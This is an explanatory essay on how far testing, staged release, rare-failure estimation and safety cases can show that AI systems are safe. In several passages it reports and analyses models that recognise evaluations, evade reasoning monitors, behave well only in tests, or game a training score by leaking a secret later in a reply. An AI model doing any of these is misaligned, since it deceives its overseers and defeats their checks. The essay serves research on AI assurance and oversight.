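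Real prior knowledge raises a different problem because it can account for nearly all of the final confidence. Littlewood and Strigini imagine an observer who wants software with a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failing, and who has seen it run for 1,000 hours without a failure. In one of their examples, the observer reaches 50% only by having put the chance at 45.8% before the test, so the test added about four percentage points.

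### Asking for less than a full prior

Reliability researchers developed conservative Bayesian inference to limit the error that a prior chosen for convenience can cause. The assessor states only a belief they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the software is free of a certain kind of fault. The method then uses the prior that gives the worst forecast among all those consistent with this belief. That prior assigns the remaining 10% probability to a single failure rate, low enough that the fault could have gone unseen in testing but high enough to matter in use.

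After a million clean tests, an assessor who was initially 90% confident that the system would never fail can be at least 97.4% sure that the next million uses will be clean. A uniform prior would give only an even chance. For the next billion uses, that minimum falls to 90.1%, almost the same as the assessor's confidence before testing. The tests would almost certainly miss a fault that appears once in 100 million uses, and it would then cause about ten failures over the next billion.

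The method shows how much the result depends on the 90% figure, but the assessor still has to justify that figure. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), which looks back at the pair's earlier paper, suggests that good engineering practice is evidence that software may have no faults, and not evidence for any particular failure rate. It is hard to believe that a language model never gives harmful answers, since Angell and colleagues got them from ordinary models by sampling often enough. It is easier to believe that a model is free of one specific flaw, which it either has or does not have. If the company in the first section knew that its suspected hidden flaw would cause a failure once in 10,000 requests, 30,000 requests without a failure would lower the probability it assigns to the flaw from 1% to about 0.05%.

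### The arguments of 1993

By the early 1990s, aircraft makers were relying on software to meet a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. In a 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to verify such reliability by testing. A system that fails once in a billion ten-hour flights runs for an average of ten billion hours before failing. Observing that failure would take about 1.14 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Butler and Finelli remark that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

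Fixing bugs as they appear does not shorten the wait enough. In one re-analysed experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and 0.08% after the sixth. At that pace, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns because common faults show up first, and the ones that remain are rarer and take longer to find. They cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way they see to rule this out is another long run without failures.

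A developer's record of success is only limited evidence that its next product will meet its target. If all n earlier products met theirs, a uniform prior gives the next one a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of doing the same. After ten successes out of ten, that probability is 92%, assuming the new product resembles the old ones. An AI company with ten trouble-free releases would have no better grounds for confidence, and its models probably change more between releases than flight software does.

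Neither paper shows that the software is unsafe. Littlewood and Strigini think engineers might reach these levels of reliability but would not know it until the product had seen a great deal of use. Regulators had to make decisions before then. In civil aviation they relied on good development practice, which Littlewood and Strigini considered far short of the assurance required. British nuclear guidelines instead told analysts never to assume that safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, which pushes designers to add separate protection. The nuclear approach seems better for AI too, because it relies on protection outside the model and does not require anyone to believe an unproven failure rate.

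*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the later safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini noted that a proposed British reactor needed a protection system 100 times more reliable than one 20 years earlier, but methods for checking reliability had not improved to match. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence its developers can gather.

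### Driverless cars after 271 million miles

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. Human drivers cause many deaths, but few per mile, because Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, a rate of at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The rule of three gives the same figure. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12 and a half years to cover that distance.

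By the end of June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. This is almost the distance RAND specified, but it does not complete RAND's test, because Waymo's main comparison counts deaths together with serious injuries, and some such crashes occurred. Waymo reports 55 fewer of these crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 95% reduction, which implies about three crashes instead of 58.

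The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) independently studied about 50 million driverless miles. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* counted 64 crashes serious enough that someone would probably have reported them to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

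The table compares the three results. The intervals account for uncertainty in the crash counts but not in the human figures, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

| Type of crash | Million miles | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death (Waymo) | 271.3 | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any injury (Waymo) | 271.3 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
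| Police-reportable (IIHS) | 50 | 64 | 203 | 68% | 60% to 76% |

This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the same kinds of streets. The evidence on deaths alone is weaker, because at RAND's rate human drivers would cause only about three over the whole distance. Even a record with no deaths would barely support the claim that Waymo's cars cause fewer.

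Waymo also lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for three places where it had no such crashes. Under the rule of three, those records should be read differently.

| Place | Million miles | Upper bound, serious crashes per million miles | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The Los Angeles record is good evidence of an improvement, and the Austin record is borderline. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had about two serious crashes over that distance, with about a 15% chance of having none. The Atlanta data alone cannot rule out that Waymo is worse than people there.

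Most of this evidence came after the cars had begun carrying passengers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, which covered 56.7 million miles, was the first study of its kind to draw statistical conclusions about airbag deployments and suspected serious injuries. Cities could accept the delay because one crash harms only a few people and everyone can see that it happened.

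### Whether the rule applies to AI tests

Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can process test inputs quickly. By their figures, a system with one input a day and tests that take a tenth of a second would need only about 1.3 years of testing to meet the aviation target. Language models have a similar advantage, because a company can run many test requests at once. Supporting a claimed failure rate of one in a million takes about three million test requests. ChatGPT received that many in less than two minutes in mid-2025, so a company that handles this much traffic can easily run enough tests. But Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that once large tests are easy to run, the question becomes whether the tests and the method of judging the answers can be trusted.

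The rule of three assumes that test requests come from the same mix as real ones. If the tests omit a kind of request that makes up 0.1% of real use, and the model always fails on it, the overall failure rate is one in 1,000 however many tests the company runs. Repeating prompts does not help. A company that collects three million answers to 1,000 prompts learns a lot about those prompts, but it still has only 1,000 trials as a sample of what users might ask.

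A bound on the failure rate from random prompts does not apply to adaptive attackers, because they reuse the prompts that work. Three million random prompts without a failure suggest that at most one in a million is dangerous, but an attacker who finds a dangerous prompt could send it every time.

A clean record can also become less informative when a company changes the model's weights, its instructions or the tools it can use, because the old tests remain relevant only as far as the new version behaves like the old one. Waymo's total has the same weakness, since it combines years of driving by software that changed over that time. A company can easily rerun its tests after each update, but it cannot rerun months of real use.

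The company also needs to notice failures when they occur. If a grader catches only 60% of them, the bound rises from 3/n to 5/n, and the company needs five million clean trials instead of three million. It can test the grader on answers already known to be harmful. Even if the grader catches 20 out of 20, it could still miss up to 14% of such answers, according to the rule's exact form. The bigger worry is a kind of failure that the grader never catches, such as a subtle error in a long piece of code, because running more trials would not reveal it.

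The method can fail completely if the model recognises tests. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reported more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated. In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, so those monitors may not detect every time it recognises a test. These findings do not show that the model behaves worse when it sees no sign of a test, but the company has to consider that possibility.

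Suppose the company has 1% credence that a model fails in real use but never in tests. Such a model is as likely to produce a clean test record as a safe model is. After three million clean tests, the credence is still about 1%, and three billion would not change it, though better tests might. If the model recognises 90% of the tests and the other 10% look like ordinary requests, the company has 300,000 useful trials and can bound the failure rate at one in 100,000, provided it can tell which tests the model recognises. Methods that go beyond counting failures can get more information from each trial, but they still depend on the model behaving in tests as it does in use.

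### Staged release

Real use avoids several of these problems, since it has the right mix of requests and nothing for the model to recognise as a test. A company can therefore release a model in stages and use each stage as evidence for the next. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini mentioned a similar idea, that some systems could face less strict requirements early in their working life. They thought this would rightly make the decision a political one about acceptable risk.

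Expanding in smaller steps lets a company stop after fewer failures. Under a uniform prior, a company with 1,000 clean uses should expect about a million failures if it goes straight to a billion uses. If it only doubles the number of uses, it should expect about one failure and can then stop. Reaching a billion from 1,000 takes 20 doublings, with an even chance of at least one failure in each. A company with good reasons for optimism could move faster, though it would be relying on those reasons more than on the record.

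Utah began a pilot of this kind on October 5, 2026. It lets an AI from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

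If no case had failed, the first 100 would put an upper bound of about 3% on the failure rate, and all 500 would lower it to about 0.6%. At 0.6%, the AI could still make 60 mistakes in 10,000 patients. Supporting a claim of one in 10,000 would take 30,000 cases without a failure, and physicians checking 50 a week would need more than 11 years to review them. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, and this restriction probably protects patients more than the statistics do, so the same 500 cases would be weak evidence for letting an AI prescribe drugs that can kill.

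Staged release works less well when the harm is large and irreversible. Suppose the invented company runs a trial that would reveal a catastrophic flaw nine times out of ten, and releases the model to everyone if the trial finds nothing. For simplicity, the trial costs nothing, brings no benefits and does not detect moderate failures. Without the trial, full release has an expected gain of 34.

| How the flaw appears in the trial | Loss in the trial | Expected gain |
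|---|---|---|
| Harmless warning signs | 0 | 79 |
| A catastrophe limited by restricted access | 1,000 | 70 |
| A catastrophe at full scale | 5,000 | 34 |

In the last row, the trial has gained the company nothing. A pandemic could fit that row, because one user might be enough to start it. The harm could also take months to appear, so that the company moves to the next stage because its record still looks clean. Restricting the trial to trusted customers makes such a disaster less likely, but it also excludes the people the company most needs to learn about, so a clean record with hospitals and banks is weak evidence about what a terrorist could do with the model.

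A company cannot take back a model's weights once it has published them. It can run the model on its own servers first, but the record from that period will cover only ordinary use with the safeguards in place. The record won't show what people do after they remove the safeguards or retrain the model, and by then the company can no longer count the failures.

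## Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

By the rule of three, a company needs about three million trials without a failure to support a claim that the failure rate is at most one in a million. Researchers can estimate the rate from far fewer trials in two ways. In importance sampling, they draw samples from a distribution in which the failure is common and then correct the estimate for the change in distribution. In extrapolation, they measure how close the model comes to failing on each test prompt and extend the pattern to prompts they have not tried. Unlike the rule of three, neither method gives an upper limit on the failure rate, and either can be badly wrong without any sign of it in the data.

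### Sampling where failures are common

Let p(x) be the probability that the model gives answer x to some prompt, and let h(x) be 1 if that answer is harmful and 0 if not. The failure rate is the sum of p(x) × h(x) over all possible answers. Now take another distribution q, the proposal, which produces harmful answers more often. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

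Σ p(x) h(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x)

The right-hand side is an average over answers drawn from q, so the company can sample from q, give each harmful answer the weight p(x)/q(x), count each harmless answer as zero, and take the average. A harmful answer that q produces 1,000 times as often as the model does counts as a thousandth of a failure.

The estimate is unbiased for any q that can produce every harmful answer the model can. This means that if the company repeated the exercise many times, the estimates would average out to the true failure rate. If q can't produce some of those answers, they are missing from the sum and the estimate is too low on average.

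Importance sampling can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. Suppose a model fails once in a million answers. The proposal distribution fails half the time and produces harmful answers in the same proportions as the model, so each harmful answer has a weight of two in a million. With 100 samples from the proposal, the estimate has a relative standard error of 10%. Ordinary sampling would need about 100 million answers for the same precision.

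The ideal proposal would produce only harmful answers, in the same relative proportions as the model produces them. Every weight would then equal the failure rate, so a single sample would give the exact result. But the company would already need to know the failure rate to calculate the ideal proposal's probabilities.

### When the weights explode

The variance of the estimate becomes very large when q rarely produces a harmful answer that the model gives comparatively often. Suppose 10% of the model's one-in-a-million failures are insults and 90% are dangerous instructions. The proposal produces insults half the time but dangerous instructions only once in 10,000 answers. Each insult has a weight of 0.0000002, and each set of instructions has a weight of 0.009, which is 45,000 times as large. With 1,000 samples, the possible results are:

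| Dangerous instructions in the sample | Chance | Estimated failures per million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5% | 0.1 |
| One | 9.0% | 9.1 |
| Two or more | 0.5% | 18 or more |

These estimates average one in a million, which is the correct value, but no single run comes close to it. Nine times out of ten, the company gets a figure ten times too low. The standard error it calculates from the same samples would be only about 3% of that figure, so the estimate would also look precise.

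### Rare words from small models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set out the problem and tested several solutions. They asked how often random strings of text, such as Spanish words or fragments of computer code, would make a small model choose one particular word or part of a word next. They found the true rates by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs of each type. They then picked words with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each method only 65,536 runs to estimate each rate.

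The two importance sampling methods changed the inputs to make the target word more likely. One adjusted each position in the input separately and did better on smaller models. The other took a random walk through whole inputs, which let it find parts of the input that mattered in combination, and did better on larger models.

They also tried estimating the rate from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, which doesn't require finding an input that triggers the word. Their main method of this type, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), splits each activation into two parts and treats them as independent. Recombining the parts of 65,536 activations gives about 4.3 billion artificial ones, enough to contain some very rare events. Importance sampling was more accurate than QLD on average, and both were better than ordinary sampling.

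That ranking depends on how the researchers scored the methods. Importance sampling gives an estimate of zero if it never finds an input that triggers the word. Wu and Hilton's score is infinite when an estimate is zero, so they first adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates, which a company would not have. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison with a score that accepts zeros and needs no such adjustment. For the rarest words, importance sampling often returned exactly zero, while QLD tended to overestimate.

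Parulekar and Liu's own method estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. A one-in-a-billion event can be broken into nine stages, each with a one-in-ten chance given the one before. At each stage, the method keeps the activations that come closest to producing the word, copies them and varies the copies. Its estimates were less biased than QLD's but more scattered. It beat QLD on two of the three models and roughly tied on the other under a score that treats over- and underestimates about equally. QLD could do better under a score that penalizes underestimates heavily, because it tends to overestimate.

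Wu and Hilton's score is of the heavily punishing type. If t is the true rate and e the estimate, it is

t/e − ln(t/e) − 1

so an estimate ten times too low scores 6.7 and one ten times too high scores 1.4. The invented company has reason to want this asymmetry. If the true chance of catastrophe is 10% and it believes 1%, it releases to everyone and loses 425 units on average. If the true chance is 1% and it believes 10%, it holds back and gives up an average gain of 34.

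Even the "true" rates in these experiments are uncertain, because a one-in-a-billion word turned up only about four times in 4.3 billion runs. The models had at most four layers. Also, a company worried about a single word could block it. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not guarantees.

Methods based on activations are still worth pursuing because sometimes nobody can find a triggering input. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambling function designed to be impossible to reverse in practice. Searching for an input that gives a particular output is hopeless, but one can estimate the probability of that output by treating the function as random. A model's secret trigger phrase might also be too hard to find by searching.

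*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that starts from a mathematical description of the inputs and calculates approximately how each layer of the network transforms it, without running any inputs. On small networks with four hidden layers, this was in some cases more than 100 times as efficient as sampling, and its advantage grew as the event became rarer. But those networks were untrained, with random weights, so the result is far from a usable test of a language model.

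### Harmful answers to a fixed prompt

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole answers. They sampled from an altered copy of each model that gives harmful answers more readily, then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. They matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, they could estimate rates of around one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful answers 95% of the time.

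These per-prompt rates can change which model looks safer. With one answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both gave harmful answers to 1.6% of requests. With 10,000 answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of requests and Qwen to 63.9%.

The evidence for the method covers only moderately rare failures. Angell and colleagues compared their estimates with 10,000 ordinary samples per request and left out requests that produced no harmful answer in those samples. This comparison tests the method down to rates of about one in 10,000, but some of the published estimates are far lower. For one question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate for Phi-4 was five in a trillion. For Qwen it was exactly zero, though the worst of 25 rephrasings had an estimated rate of 14%. The zero is more likely due to the limits of the sample than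 to Qwen being unable to answer the original wording harmfully.

The automated judge's false alarms also limit how low a rate the method can measure. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 100,000, the estimate should be about one in 100,000 even for a perfectly safe model. Calculating each answer's weight also requires its probability under both models, and altering the model as Angell and colleagues did requires access to the model's parameters. Developers have both the probabilities and the parameters, but outside auditors often don't.

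### Text that appears once in a hundred trillion tries

Dorman and colleagues borrowed their methods from physics, where researchers use them to simulate rare changes in molecules. They studied a tiny model trained on children's stories and asked how often it would write something very hard to read. Their proposals multiply the model's own probability for each text by

e^(−λφ)

where φ is a standard measure of reading difficulty and λ controls how strongly the proposal favours hard or easy text. To draw samples, they cut an existing story at a random point, let the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the result by a rule that produces the right proportions in the long run.

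With this choice, the model's own probability appears in both p and q, so it cancels out of the weights. To compute the weights, the researchers needed only the texts, their difficulty scores and some scaling constants estimated from the same samples. They also pooled samples from ten strengths of λ in each direction, so that at least one proposal would cover each level of difficulty well. Pooling makes enormous weights, like those in the example of insults and instructions, less likely.

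With about eight million generations, Dorman and colleagues could study texts that they estimate would appear once in a hundred trillion ordinary tries. One, a story about a rhinoceros, broke down into the syllable "ru" repeated dozens of times. Estimates for texts this rare are rough. Some changed by nearly their full value when the researchers doubled the length of their sampling runs, so they consider the estimates probably right to within an order of magnitude.

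The work required about a billion tokens (words or parts of words). At the rate Dorman and colleagues quote for Google's Gemini, that is less than three seconds of traffic, but it produced an estimate for only one prompt. The larger obstacle is that most serious harms do not vary gradually. Reading difficulty does, so the sampler can move towards harder text a little at a time, whereas an answer either contains a working recipe for a weapon or does not. They suggest using a smoother measure that rises as the text gets closer to the harm. The estimate would then depend on that measure, because failures would stay rare in the samples if the measure did not rise as the text approached them.

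Importance sampling also works by producing failures, and Schwarzer and Niekum point out that deliberately causing many severe ones may be dangerous even during an evaluation. A harmful answer does no damage if only an automated judge reads it, but an agent with access to real systems could cause harm during the test. This is one reason to prefer extrapolation, which can work from tests without any failures.

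### Extending a line from the riskiest prompts

A single answer shows only whether the model failed. The elicitation probability of a prompt, the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the behaviour, carries more information. A prompt that works 1% of the time is a warning even if the company's one sample was harmless. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, using natural logarithms:

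ψ = −log(−log p)

The score increases with p. It is −2.63 for a one-in-a-million chance, −1.51 for 1.1% and 0.37 for 50%.

Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. Jones and colleagues assume that among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of this share falls along a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For a wide range of distributions, the largest values follow one of three standard patterns, and the Gumbel pattern gives this straight line. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to rarer prompts.

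Suppose the invented company tests 1,000 prompts, the highest elicitation probability is 1.1%, and the fitted slope a is −5. For simplicity, let the line pass exactly through the top score. The forecast for a million prompts takes four steps:

1. The top score is −log(−log 0.011) = −1.51, and about one prompt in 1,000 reaches it.
2. Going from one prompt in 1,000 to one in a million lowers log S by log 1,000, or 6.91.
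3. With a slope of −5, the score rises by 6.91/5 = 1.38, to about −0.12.
4. Converting back, p = e^(−e^0.12), which is about 32%.

Although no test prompt worked more than about once in 90 tries, the company should expect one prompt in a million to work about a third of the time.

The total risk is higher still. If the line holds and the model answers each of the million prompts once, the riskiest 1% of prompts would produce about 54 failures. The original test would probably have shown no failures, because its ten riskiest prompts together had only about a 3% chance of producing one when sampled once each.

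The forecast depends on a slope fitted to ten points, and that slope can easily be off by a third. A slope of −3.5 would change the forecast from 32% to 53%, and a slope of −6.5 would change it to 21%. These forecasts are close enough to be useful only because the top test prompt was already fairly risky. If its elicitation probability had been 10^(−20), the same slopes would give forecasts of about one in 600 and one in eight million, respectively.

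### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's Claude models, using requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. They made forecasts using 100 to 1,000 of these requests and compared the forecasts with results on much larger sets. As a baseline, they also fitted a bell curve to all the scores, whereas the method fits a line to the top ten. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

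| Quantity | Line through the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold, from 1,000 tests | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 tests | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. But 72% of the forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten, so the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. When the researchers forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. The line underestimated 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Underestimates matter because they can lead a company to release a model it should have held back.

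Many of the errors were in probabilities too small to matter, and in absolute terms the average error for the highest elicitation probability was below two percentage points. Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, which is quick to compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled answers and checked them for a revealing keyword. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, probably in part because the probabilities were much higher.

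The longest forecasts covered about three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion uses would cover six. The line would have to stay straight for twice as far as Jones and colleagues have checked, though they think this requires only slightly more extrapolation on their logarithmic scale.

In a summary for general readers, Jones and colleagues compare the method to measuring a lake's temperature at several shallow depths and using the pattern to predict the temperature further down. Many lakes turn cold abruptly at a certain depth, which shallow measurements could miss, and the method may fail in a similar way.

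### Prompts that the test set does not contain

Schwarzer and Niekum worked out where the forecast's errors come from. Some error comes from noise, because the ten highest scores vary between test sets. With the usual way of fitting the line, this noise makes the forecast slightly too high on average. Curvature also causes error. The forecast is too low if risk among very rare prompts rises faster than the line does, and too high if risk levels off. The most serious error occurs when deployment includes a rare, risky kind of prompt that the test set lacks. The line then describes only the ordinary prompts, and the forecast can be far too low.

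They looked for these errors in eleven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, using real user prompts labeled toxic in WildChat, a public dataset of conversations. They based the risk score on the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. For every model, the typical forecast from 44 test prompts was too low for at least one deployment size. At each model's worst deployment size, the true figure was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier to forecast.

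Forty-four prompts is a small test, and an offensive first word is a minor harm, but forecasts from larger tests were also wrong. In a separate check on WildChat, which used the probability of harmful words and deployment sets ten times the size of the test set, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. A company therefore cannot fix the problem by multiplying every forecast by the same safety factor.

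These results are worse than those of Jones and colleagues, perhaps because the prompts differed. For each substance, Jones and colleagues had one model write all the requests from one instruction, so the requests were probably similar. Real users send more varied prompts, and a few can be quite unlike the rest.

In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, dangerous prompts made up 0.32% of the total, so a random test set of 44 had about an 87% chance of containing none. If scores on ordinary prompts carry little information about scores on the rare dangerous ones, no forecasting method that uses only ordinary prompts can predict the rare scores, however it draws the line. The rule of three avoids this problem because it only puts an upper limit on how common the missing prompts are, not on how risky they are.

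### Training the model to suit the forecast

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that the simple forecast becomes accurate. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large set that stands in for deployment. They forecast the highest scores in the large set from the small one, measure the error, and adjust the model to reduce it.

Training a model on the forecast error alone can make it predictable by making it worse. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret while users tried to extract it. Training this way, with a single fixed split of the prompts, cut the squared error from 2.9 to 0.33 but raised the highest chance of a leak from about 11% to more than 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum's main method therefore blocks any part of an adjustment that would raise a prompt's risk score.

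With that safeguard, training reduced the squared error about 60-fold on passwords the model had not trained on. Training only to lower the risk, and correcting the forecast afterwards without changing the model, each reduced it less than sixfold. The highest chance of a leak also fell by about 40 orders of magnitude. In a grid world where an agent had to reach a goal without hitting traps, the squared error fell 14-fold, about the same as the 15-fold reduction from ordinary training on the task. The errors themselves, before squaring, shrank about eightfold on the passwords and fourfold in the grid world.

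The results on real prompts are weaker. In the first runs on toxic WildChat prompts, the forecasts improved, but the models stopped giving usable replies and wrote mostly asterisks. A version designed to change the model as little as possible kept replies normal and reduced the squared error about threefold. It improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum trained no models with more than 8 billion parameters.

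The method also needs examples of the rare prompts to train on, so it does not help with kinds of failure for which the company has no examples. Training against any score can also make the score less trustworthy. For example, a model scored on the first word of its reply could learn to leak the password in the second. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from each of several versions of a 4-billion-parameter model. The original leaked the password in 388 of them and the trained version in none. A company that used this method would need similar checks, with measurements not used in training.

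### Choosing the failure and the inputs

Both families of method require the company to define failure in advance, precisely enough for a program to score it, so neither can score failures nobody has imagined. Defining failure is easy for a password and much harder for an agent that sabotages a project over several days. Wu and Hilton suggest that another model could supply the definition, for example by answering whether a piece of code contains bugs. This makes many more failures measurable, but the other model's mistakes then affect the estimate. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could cause harm that its judge does not detect.

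The test inputs also have to resemble those in deployment. Importance sampling can correct for a proposal distribution that the company chose, because the company knows both sets of probabilities, but it can't correct for a change in what users ask, because nobody knows the probabilities of future requests. An attacker who learns from each attempt changes those probabilities deliberately.

Wu and Hilton suggest a way around this for a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. The company would define a distribution broad enough to give at least a tiny probability to any input the model might receive in use, then estimate the chance of a catastrophic action under that distribution. This would require accurate estimates of extremely small probabilities in large models, but the existing evidence comes from models with a few layers.

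More practically, Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to forecast after release. The highest elicitation probability so far shows how close the model has come to a failure. This suits a staged release, because the company could refit the line at each stage and extend it only as far as the next. The company would still have to notice when users or attackers changed their behaviour.

None of these methods estimates how much harm a bad answer does. To fill in the invented table, the company would have to combine the rate of dangerous answers with the chance that somebody acts on one and succeeds. Even if it knew that chance exactly, a tenfold error in the rate could change which option has the highest expected value. If the company estimated a 1% chance of catastrophe, the true chance could be anywhere from 0.1%, where full release has the highest expected value, to 10%, where holding back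 does. An estimate of one in 10,000 would be more useful, because full release would still have the highest expected value if the true chance were ten times as high.

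## Safety cases and how much confidence they justify

Even when a company's tests and forecasts are good, someone has to judge whether they show that a system is safe to release. In several industries, the developer makes a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. AI researchers took it up seriously in 2024.

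### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The table shows how the invented company might fill them in for a restricted release.

| Part | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | States what the system has to achieve | The chance of catastrophe in the next year is at most 0.1% |
| Context | States the conditions under which the claim holds | 200 vetted customers, constant monitoring, no access to the weights |
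| Argument | Explains why the evidence supports the claim | The model cannot plan a serious attack alone, and monitors would catch a customer who tried to use it for one |
| Evidence | Supports each step of the argument | Capability tests, attempts to evade the monitors, forecasts of rare failures |

A safety case includes test results and an argument for why they show the system is safe. For example, a company that reports a model's score on a biology test must also explain why a model with that score is unlikely to help anyone start a pandemic. Buhl and colleagues put the burden of proof on the developer, so reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise.

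A safety case states the context it applies to, so it can expire when that context changes. In one sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the developer allows for a year of expected improvements in the prompts and software that people build around the model. Once progress uses up that allowance, the developer has to write a new case, even if the model itself hasn't changed.

The developer normally writes the safety case, an independent reviewer checks it, and a board of directors or a regulator decides whether the system can be released. Sometimes the regulator also does the review. The developer's staff know the most about the system, but they are also the people who most want to release it. The reviewer has less interest in the release but knows less about the system, and may see only what the developer chooses to show.

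### Splitting the top claim

"This system will not cause a catastrophe" is too broad to test. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, propose six steps for breaking it down:

1. Define the whole system, including the models, other software and staff, and where it will operate.
2. List specific unacceptable outcomes, such as the model's weights leaving the company's servers.
3. Justify assumptions about the setting, for example that customers who retrain the model will follow the terms of service.
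4. Divide the system into smaller parts, such as one agent and the program that monitors it.
5. Argue that each part is unlikely to cause an unacceptable outcome by itself.
6. Argue that the parts are unlikely to cause one together.

The last step is easy to neglect. A safety case that covered each agent separately would have missed the message board that OpenAI's agents used before the attack on Hugging Face.

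Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument for the individual claims, and they expect developers to move from the first kind toward the fourth as models become more capable.

| Argument | What the developer claims | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model could not cause the outcome even without restrictions | Users find better prompts or tools than the testers did |
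| Control | The model could not cause it with the safeguards in place | The model or a user gets round the safeguards |
| Trustworthiness | The model could cause it but will not | The model misbehaves on rare inputs, or behaves well only until it has a good opportunity |
| Deference | Reliable AI advisers judge the model to be safe | The advisers are mistaken or untrustworthy |

An inability argument is usually the easiest to test. The testers list ways to cause the outcome, design easier tasks that anyone carrying out those plans would have to be able to do, and train the model on those tasks. If the model still fails, it probably can't carry out the plans. But the testers have to show that they are nearly as inventive as the attackers, which Clymer and colleagues admit could be difficult.

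A company can assign a probability to each claim in a safety case and combine the probabilities. If four unacceptable outcomes each have a 0.03% chance, the chance that at least one occurs could be as high as 0.12%, which would exceed a 0.1% limit. This total doesn't include outcomes that nobody thought to list.

### What safety engineers find missing

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York think AI researchers have borrowed the name and the diagrams of safety cases without enough of the practice behind them. Their main complaint is that AI researchers have mostly written about what a developer should argue once a model exists and someone wants to release it. In other industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and keep revising it until the system is retired.

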